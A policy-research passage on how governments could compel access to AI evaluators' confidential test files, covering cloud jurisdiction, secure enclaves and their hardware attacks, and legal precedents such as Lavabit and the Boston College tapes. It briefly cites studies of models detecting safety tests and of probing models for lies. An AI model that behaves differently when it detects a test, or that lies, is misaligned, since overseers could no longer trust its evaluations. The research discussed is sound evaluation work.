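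Many Europeans reason about the United States in the same way. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data hosted by Microsoft would never go to foreign authorities without French approval. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it." The inquiry's summary, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, treats his answer as confirmation that US law exposes French data wherever Microsoft stores it. The senators recommended that public cloud contracts exclude providers subject to such foreign laws.

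Carniaux conceded that disclosure was legally possible, but according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*, he also testified that Microsoft's transparency reports showed no European company affected in recent years. He added that Microsoft promises customers to resist unfounded requests and tries to redirect the authorities to the customer. His colleague Pierre Lagarde said European customers' data had stayed inside the EU since January 2025. Storing data in the EU does not remove the exposure, because the CLOUD Act covers data a provider controls, wherever it is stored.

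The French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records sworn evidence that representatives of three US cloud companies gave to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. Microsoft said it had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to foreign authorities. Amazon Web Services said no demand, including those with secrecy requirements, had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google said US law limited what it could disclose about FISA demands. It publishes figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff knew nothing more precise.

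These statements suggest that the US rarely demands a foreign organisation's cloud files. But they are the companies' own accounts, and an evaluator of frontier models probably has more to interest an intelligence agency than most of the customers they cover do.

Cory thinks the CLOUD Act gets too much attention abroad, since US procedures, unlike Chinese ones, are visible and open to challenge. This argument is convincing for warrants, because a judge must approve each one. It is less so for section 702, under which a secret court approves general procedures and not individual targets. The French Senate's summary blurs this difference by saying both laws let the US government demand data with a judge's authorisation.

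The European concern applies most clearly to tests of European models. If a French evaluator tests a French developer's model and stores the results with a US cloud company, the US government may have no other practical way to get them than through that company. When the model belongs to a US developer, the government can usually demand the confidential information from the developer, so the cloud company adds little risk.

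European evaluators could avoid US hosts. France certifies some cloud services under its SecNumCloud security standard, which is meant to exclude providers subject to foreign laws. Google's representative told the inquiry that Google cannot qualify because it is American. S3NS, a service that does qualify, runs on Google's technology, but the French defence company Thales controls it and Google has only a non-voting observer. Moving an evaluator's files there would largely prevent the US government from obtaining them through the host, but the French government could still do so.

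### Neutral locations

Singapore is an obvious candidate for a neutral location. Its AI safety institute took part in Google's enclave trial, and private evaluators there test both US and Chinese models. One of them, Neo Research, measured how often models recognise that they are being tested. The models included Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

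Singapore's police can order a firm to produce documents for an investigation under the Criminal Procedure Code. Which foreign governments can also compel access to the files depends largely on the host. The table assumes an independent Singaporean evaluator with no office, staff or parent company in the United States or China, and it leaves out demands to the developer.

| Where the evaluator keeps its files | United States | China |
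|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, data centre in Singapore | Can demand readable files from the host | Would normally have to ask Singapore for help |
| Chinese cloud company, data centre in Singapore | Would normally have to ask Singapore for help, unless the host also operates in the United States | Can demand readable files from the host |
| US cloud company, with encryption keys that only the evaluator holds | Can obtain encrypted files and account records from the host | Would normally have to ask Singapore for help |
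| The evaluator's own servers | Would normally have to ask Singapore for help | Would normally have to ask Singapore for help |

With a US host, a Singaporean evaluator may be in a weaker position than a British one. The CLOUD Act gives the host an extra ground for objecting only if the evaluator's country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, which Britain has and Singapore does not appear to have. Either evaluator could be targeted under section 702.

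Locating an evaluator in a neutral country cannot protect a US developer's secrets from the US government, which can still demand them from the developer. A neutral location helps more when two parties refuse to send secrets to each other's countries. A Chinese developer that would never use an evaluator in California might accept one in Singapore that runs its own servers. Singapore's government would then be a concern, but it may seem less threatening than the US government. The evaluator would lose much of this advantage if it opened a San Francisco office with access to all its files, because the US government could try to compel that office to hand them over.

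### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, including the government. This makes p_M effectively 100% for the weights and the architecture needed to run them, so an evaluator cannot add to the risk that the government obtains them.

Evaluators can also study a downloadable model in depth without a confidentiality agreement. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined the internal activity of four downloadable models for signs of lying. The models came from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, which are based in three countries. With a closed model, the researchers would have needed the developer's permission and perhaps a secure room.

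Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the training data, the full training method or records of internal incidents. An evaluator that receives any of these, or that tests the model before its release, is in the same position as one that tests a closed model.

Even when a model's weights are open, an evaluator's test questions and results remain exposed to its government because they are still in the evaluator's files. But open weights let the evaluator keep the questions from the developer by running the model on its own machines instead of through the developer's API.

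### Whether fear of legal demands reduces access

Developers limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They identify the risk of leaks and the demands on developers' staff as the main obstacles to wider access, but they consider leaks unlikely and think ordinary safeguards can manage both problems. Goyal and colleagues cite trade secrets and privacy as the reasons for companies' reluctance. All these reasons would apply even if no government could compel disclosure.

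There is much less evidence about legal demands. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited the outside researchers to seven agreed questions, did not let them query the main model in the attack, and could redact non-public information from their report. At about the same time, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. A cautious lawyer might well have wanted the researchers to take away as little information as possible. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to protect an unreleased model, and it has not publicly linked the limits to legal demands.

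Anthropic's refusal to show embedded evaluators its communications with lawyers is a clearer case. The company probably wants to protect its legal privilege. The refusal affects a narrow class of documents and leaves evaluators free to test the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with evaluators after the FTC's October demands, as they had publicly promised, but they might have offered more access without the inquiry. A better test of the inquiry's effect would compare the terms developers offered before and after the demands, or the terms they offer evaluators in different countries. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

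How much restricted access weakens an audit depends on the test. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Deeper access mattered most when the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. Access to one hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by language models.

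The first two experiments used small classifiers trained for the study, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. The results do suggest that a developer worried about legal demands could sometimes offer an evaluator more queries instead of deeper access. Each extra query would still leave a transcript that a government could demand, unless the evaluator kept only the totals.

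## Whether protections have held against government demands

No AI evaluator has publicly fought a government demand for its records, so evidence on whether its protections would hold has to come from other fields. Email and phone companies have fought orders to help investigators read encrypted data, and their cases test the claim that a well-designed enclave leaves a government with nothing useful to demand. Governments have also asked for records from auditors, a university, a statistics agency and a methadone clinic, which had each promised secrecy or owed it by law, and only the clinic withheld everything.

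### Lavabit's encryption keys

Lavabit was a small US email company run by its owner, Ladar Levison. Paying customers could have their stored messages encrypted so that, in theory, only they could read them. In June 2013 the US government obtained a court order to install a device on Lavabit's system that would record one customer's login times, contacts and similar data as they passed through. The order did not cover the contents of messages.

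According to Judge G. Steven Agee's 2014 opinion in *In re: Under Seal*, Levison then told FBI agents that the customer had turned on encryption. He also led them to believe that he could decrypt the information but would not, because he did not want to defeat his own system. The weak point was a different layer of encryption, which protected traffic between customers and Lavabit's servers. Lavabit held the private keys for this layer and had only five key pairs for more than 400,000 customers, so anyone with the private keys could read every customer's traffic.

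Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or earlier if his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not have checked his work. In July a judge issued a warrant for the keys, and on 1 August he ordered Lavabit to hand them over. Levison supplied an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge then imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison gave the government usable keys. He also shut the company down. By then the government had lost six weeks of data about its target.

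The appeals court upheld the penalty in April 2014 but did not decide whether the surveillance statute can require a company to surrender its keys. Just Security explains that Lavabit had waived the point. *United States v. Lavabit* (Homan and Kincaid, 2013) adds that Levison's single-sentence objection in the lower court did not preserve the issue for appeal. The case is therefore a weak legal precedent, but it shows how quickly a court can overcome the resistance of a small firm that holds a key.

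An evaluator that encrypts its files and keeps the keys is in much the same position as Lavabit. The trial judge in Lavabit's case was willing to let the government have keys that would open every customer's traffic, because he thought it reasonable to expect the government to collect only the target's. If an evaluator protected four developers' files with one key, an order about one developer could expose the other three. Using a separate key for each developer would avoid this.

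### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In its dispute with the FBI, Apple had no key to hand over. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used. Neither the FBI nor Apple knew the passcode, and the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple could write a version of the phone's software without this limit, and only Apple could sign that software so that the phone would accept it.

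On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones*, the order required Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcode guesses electronically, and remove the delays between guesses. The Justice Department argued in *Apple iPhone Access MOTION to COMPEL* (2016) that Apple had to obey the order because it "retains the technical ability to comply." Apple replied that the software needed to do this would create a way into all such phones.

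No appeals court chose between them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government said on 21 March, the day before the hearing, that an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone. It reported success a week later, and the judge cancelled her order on 29 March.

On 29 February, a magistrate judge in New York had reached the opposite view about another iPhone, ruling that the All Writs Act did not authorise such an order, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The government appealed, then dropped the case when someone provided the passcode. The nearest Supreme Court authority is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), which upheld an order for a phone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The company used such devices itself and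 the burden was small. Requiring a company to write new software to defeat its own security is a bigger demand, and courts have not settled whether the Act authorises it.

The maker of an enclave's chip is in Apple's position. It does not have the data, but the parties trust whatever it signs. The FBI's eventual success shows that a government with physical possession of the machine may be able to hire someone else to break in.

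### The UK's notices to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service, creates the encryption keys on customers' devices. The Record explains that Apple never holds these keys and so cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. According to Computer Weekly, a tribunal document based on "assumed facts" indicated that the notice went beyond the optional setting and covered all data customers store on iCloud.

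Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way into it. New customers could no longer turn it on, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says existing users were to get "a period of time" to turn it off. Without the setting, Apple holds keys to most of what a customer backs up and can hand over readable copies under a warrant. The notice therefore achieved part of its purpose in Britain even though Apple never broke its own encryption.

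Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The United States also objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued another notice the month before. According to Singh's *Apple vs UK Government*, the new notice applies only to users in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple began a second in July 2026.

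The government tried to keep even the existence of the first case secret, but lost in April 2025. It then refused to confirm that any notice existed. The tribunal's judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) considered that refusal in September 2026, partly in sessions from which they excluded Apple and the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim. On 19 November they ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew of the notice.

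The notice's requirements are still secret, and further proceedings will decide whether the tribunal can reveal them, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has spent nearly two years in litigation without a ruling on whether either notice was lawful.

A cloud host that received such a notice might be unable to tell its customers. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss details with Congress. An enclave would reduce the harm from this secrecy, because attestation would let the evaluator detect any change to the software and stop before sending any data, even if it did not learn the reason for the change.

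### Physical attacks on enclaves

Attestation gives no such warning if someone tampers with the machine itself. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat an enclave with a small device attached to the server's memory, which requires access to the inside of the machine. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* puts the parts for TEE.fail at under $1,000, and the device for Battering RAM costs about $50.

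WireTap and Battering RAM work against servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, also works against the current type and affects the main enclave products of Intel and AMD. The researchers showed that an attacker could use keys stolen through TEE.fail to undermine NVIDIA's protected AI processors, because these rely on an Intel or AMD enclave to verify them. Google's 2026 trial used Intel and NVIDIA hardware from product families that the attack affects.

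The manufacturers do not regard the attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company's protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about a related report. Intel's notice on the two earlier attacks says a feature of some newer processors offers extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises customers to check how well their host physically protects its machines. Software updates cannot fix the weakness that Battering RAM uses, according to SecurityWeek, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a full fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption.

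Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. *TEE Anchor* partly defends the manufacturers on the grounds that outsiders would struggle to install a device in a well-guarded data centre. This is a good answer to the risk of theft, but it does not help against compelled access, because the company that guards the data centre would receive the order.

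Some flaws can be exploited without opening the machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that a host's administrator could use to interfere with enclaves on certain recent processors. AMD has released or scheduled fixes. Trask and colleagues note that the attestation shows which firmware version a machine runs, so a developer or evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix.

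### Orders to the host, the chip maker and the attestation service

An enclave blocks most government orders for data from a finished test. To read data from a future test, a government has to recruit one of the enclave's suppliers in advance, so it can still make its demand, but to a different firm.

| Order | What the recipient could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| To the evaluator, for the developer's weights | Nothing, because it never had them | The government has to go to the developer |
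| To the host, after the test | Hand over encrypted copies | The enclave defeats the order, unless someone had tampered with the machine beforehand |
| To the host, to copy the memory during a test | Hand over encrypted copies | The enclave defeats the order, unless the host can exploit a flaw |
| To the host, to load altered software | Load it, but the fingerprint changes | The enclave defeats the order if the parties check the fingerprint |
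| To the host, to attach a device to the server | Possibly read the data or steal the machine's keys | The government may succeed without the parties noticing |
| To the attestation service, to approve altered software | Sign a false report | The government may succeed if the parties rely on that service |
| To the chip maker, to vouch for a false chip | Sign a certificate for a key the government controls | The government may succeed if the host also cooperates |
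| To the developer or evaluator, for its own secrets or the results | Hand them over | The enclave makes no difference |

Whether a government could lawfully issue the orders that might succeed depends on the country and the supplier. In the United States, surveillance orders often require a communications company to give technical assistance, as the first order to Lavabit did. A cloud host would find it hard to argue that it is too remote from the data, but making it attach a device to its own server would go well beyond what New York Telephone had to do. A chip maker does not carry the customer's communications, so the government would probably have to rely on the All Writs Act, as it did against Apple. China's duty to cooperate covers both hosts and chip makers.

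Timing also protects the parties. The 2024 trial took 28 minutes. To gain access to a test that short, an investigator would have to know about it, obtain an order and prepare the machine before the test began, which is much harder than asking for a transcript a year later. A government with a long-standing interest in a particular host could still prepare machines in advance, but the parties can reduce that risk by choosing the host at short notice or using one outside the government's jurisdiction.

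### Arthur Young and the auditor's working papers

Ordinary promises of confidentiality have a longer record in court. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the promise was an accountant's professional duty to keep a client's affairs private, which has an exception for valid legal demands. Arthur Young audited the oil company Amerada Hess. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found questionable payments in the company's accounts and issued a summons for the auditor's files, including an analysis of which of the company's tax positions might fail and how much it might then owe. Amerada Hess told Arthur Young not to comply.

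An appeals court protected the analysis, reasoning that companies would otherwise stop being candid with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this part of the decision, so the IRS was entitled to the papers. The Court noted that Congress had given the IRS a broad power to summon records and that federal law recognised no privilege for accountants. It also described the auditor as a "public watchdog" with duties to investors as well as to the client. The Court doubted that companies would become much less candid, because hiding information would risk a bad audit opinion. It said Congress should narrow the power if it was too broad.

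A demand for an AI evaluator's working notes would closely resemble this case. An evaluator's list of the ways a safeguard might fail would be as useful to an investigator as the tax analysis was to the IRS. The candour argument is stronger for AI evaluators, because a developer can usually stop using an evaluator, while a listed company must have an auditor. But a US court would probably still tell the evaluator to take that argument to Congress.

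Despite its victory, the IRS has generally kept to a policy of requesting such papers only in unusual circumstances, with exceptions for certain tax shelters. This policy has protected auditors' clients more than the law has, but the agency can change it at any time.

### The Boston College tapes

Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. The interviewees signed agreements that the college would release nothing before their deaths without their consent. The project director's contract with the college limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the interviewees' agreements did not mention this limit.

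In 2011 US prosecutors subpoenaed Boston College's taped interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries. They acted under a legal assistance treaty on behalf of British authorities, who were investigating the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville in Belfast. The college handed over its interviews with Brendan Hughes, who had died, and contested the rest. A federal judge reviewed the interviews privately and ordered the college to release many of them. In 2013 an appeals court reduced the material covered by one subpoena from 85 interviews to 11 because the others were not relevant enough. The researchers brought their own challenge and lost. The appeals court relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let journalists withhold their sources from a grand jury.

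Despite the college's promise of confidentiality to the interviewees, police in Northern Ireland used the tapes when they questioned Gerry Adams, then the leader of Sinn Féin, for four days in 2014. They released him without charge. The main prosecution that followed was of Ivor Bell, a veteran republican. In 2019 a judge ruled his alleged interview unreliable and inadmissible, and the jury acquitted him on the judge's direction.

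Of these cases, this one most resembles the situation of an evaluator that stores transcripts. A private organisation held sensitive records for research, no statute protected them, and a foreign government wanted them. The treaty gave British police a route to records they could not have demanded from the college directly. A developer that chooses a foreign evaluator to keep its secrets from its own government should expect that government to try the same route. The hearing was still worthwhile because it kept most of the interviews covered by that subpoena from the police.

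### Census returns in the Second World War

The US census law of 1929, which governed the 1940 census, allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics. In early 1942 the bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans down to the city block. The counts contained no names, but the army used them to plan the forced removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast.

In March 1942 Congress also changed the rule through the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give individual census records to other agencies for use in the war. The researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson reported in 2007 that the Census Bureau used this power in August 1943. The Treasury had asked for information on people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and within about a week the bureau supplied the names, addresses and other details of 79 of them. No court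 heard an objection, because the people concerned did not know about the disclosure.

Congress let the provision lapse in 1947 and later made the protection stronger than it had been before the war. One improvement followed *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), in which the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census reports because the law protected only the Census Bureau's originals. Congress extended the protection to those copies in 1962. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), two local governments sought the bureau's address lists, and the Court held that the statute barred their release.

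The wartime disclosures are closer to government testing than to private evaluation, because the government already had the records. If a developer gives test results to an agency that promises to limit their use, a later emergency law could likewise remove that limit. The *St. Regis* case applies directly to private evaluators, because the 2015 cybersecurity law has the same gap.

### Chinese companies' audit papers

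Chinese rules barred audit firms in China from sending their working papers abroad without official approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the papers on several Chinese companies that it suspected of fraud. In December 2012, the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks and one other firm for refusing to supply the papers.

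The firms argued that complying would break Chinese law. A judge at the SEC rejected this defence in January 2014 and suspended the four large firms from auditing US-listed companies for six months, but the suspension did not take effect because they appealed. In February 2015 each of the four agreed to pay $500,000, and the SEC put the case on hold. By then the Chinese securities regulator had begun to give the SEC the documents it had asked for, so the United States obtained them with the Chinese government's consent.

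Routine inspections remained a separate dispute. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must inspect the auditors of all US-listed companies, but China kept it from doing so freely for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress passed a law to stop trading in any company whose auditor the board could not inspect for three years in a row. It later shortened the period to two years. The law put well over 100 Chinese companies at risk of losing their US listings.

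China signed an inspection agreement in August 2022. That autumn more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. They chose the audits themselves, saw complete working papers and interviewed the firms' staff. The inspectors could read some sensitive material, such as personal data, in full but could not take it away. The board announced in December 2022 that it had obtained full access. It has inspected Chinese firms since then, and the agreement appears to remain in force. If China obstructs the board again, the board can say so and start the two-year period at any time.

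The Chinese rules withstood subpoenas and court proceedings for years, but China let inspectors see audit papers after the United States threatened the companies' access to investors. An evaluator in China could expect similar protection from US demands for as long as the Chinese government wanted to provide it. But China had little to lose by disclosing most audit papers, and it would probably resist longer if the demand were for information about the weaknesses of a frontier model with military uses.

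### The methadone clinic's photographs

In 1972 a witness to a killing in Manhattan told police she thought she had seen the killer at one of the clinics in New York City's methadone treatment programme. A prosecutor subpoenaed the clinic's photographs of Black male patients aged 21 to 35. Robert Newman, who directed the programme, refused to hand them over, and a court held him in contempt.

The programme had a federal grant of confidentiality under the 1970 law that created today's research certificates. Prosecutors argued that a 1972 statute let courts order the release of drug patients' records for good cause. In *People v. Newman* (1973), New York's highest court held that the 1972 statute had not repealed the stronger protection in the 1970 law, and it overturned the contempt ruling. The clinic kept all the photographs after the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

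The protection held in a murder investigation, where a court would have been under the most pressure to find an exception, and police lost what may have been their best chance of identifying the killer. An AI evaluator would be in Newman's position only if Congress extended such a law to developers' secrets. The decision is more than 50 years old and comes from a state court, so it does not guarantee that a federal court would read a new statute as strictly.

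### Why some promises held and others failed

The table compares the five cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Who had custody | Did a statute bar the demand? | Could a court hear an objection? | What the authorities obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Young | The auditor | No | Yes | The right to the disputed papers |
| Boston College | The college | No | Yes | Some interviews, after an appeal removed most of those under one subpoena |
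| Wartime census | A government agency | Yes in 1940, no for war uses from March 1942 | Not in practice, because nobody told the people affected | Block counts, then 79 people's details |
| Chinese audit papers | Audit firms in China | Chinese law did, US law did not | Yes in the United States | Papers through the Chinese regulator, then direct inspections |
| Methadone clinic | The clinic | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

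In these cases, a hearing alone was never enough to keep a promise of confidentiality. It reduced what Boston College had to hand over, because the judges could compare each interview with the investigation. It did not help Arthur Young once the Supreme Court had found no privilege to apply. Newman won because he had both a statute and a court willing to enforce it. The census shows how protection can fail when a statute is the only safeguard and the custodian is part of the government that wants to change the law.

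Most US evaluators today are in the same position as Boston College. They hold their own transcripts, no statute bars a subpoena, and a judge would hear their objections. They can therefore expect courts to reject their claim of confidentiality but narrow the demand, provided they learn of it in time. A secrecy order to their cloud host would remove their chance to have the demand narrowed.

Five well-known cases cannot show how often promises of confidentiality fail, but they are better evidence of what courts do when an agency insists. People remember disputes that reached a high court, whereas an agency that accepts a summary or drops its request leaves no ruling. The IRS's restraint after 1984 suggests that many such demands are never made.

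Encryption might have changed the result in Boston. If the college had stored only encrypted tapes and each interviewee had kept the key, the subpoena would have produced nothing readable. The police would have had to approach the interviewees, most of whom lived within reach of British or Irish courts. Under a British law of 2000, a person can be imprisoned for refusing to surrender a key. An evaluator that returns its transcripts to the developer in encrypted form and keeps no key would have the same protection as the college. The developer would then receive the demand, as it does with on-site review, but no one, including the evaluator, could reread the transcripts without the developer's help.
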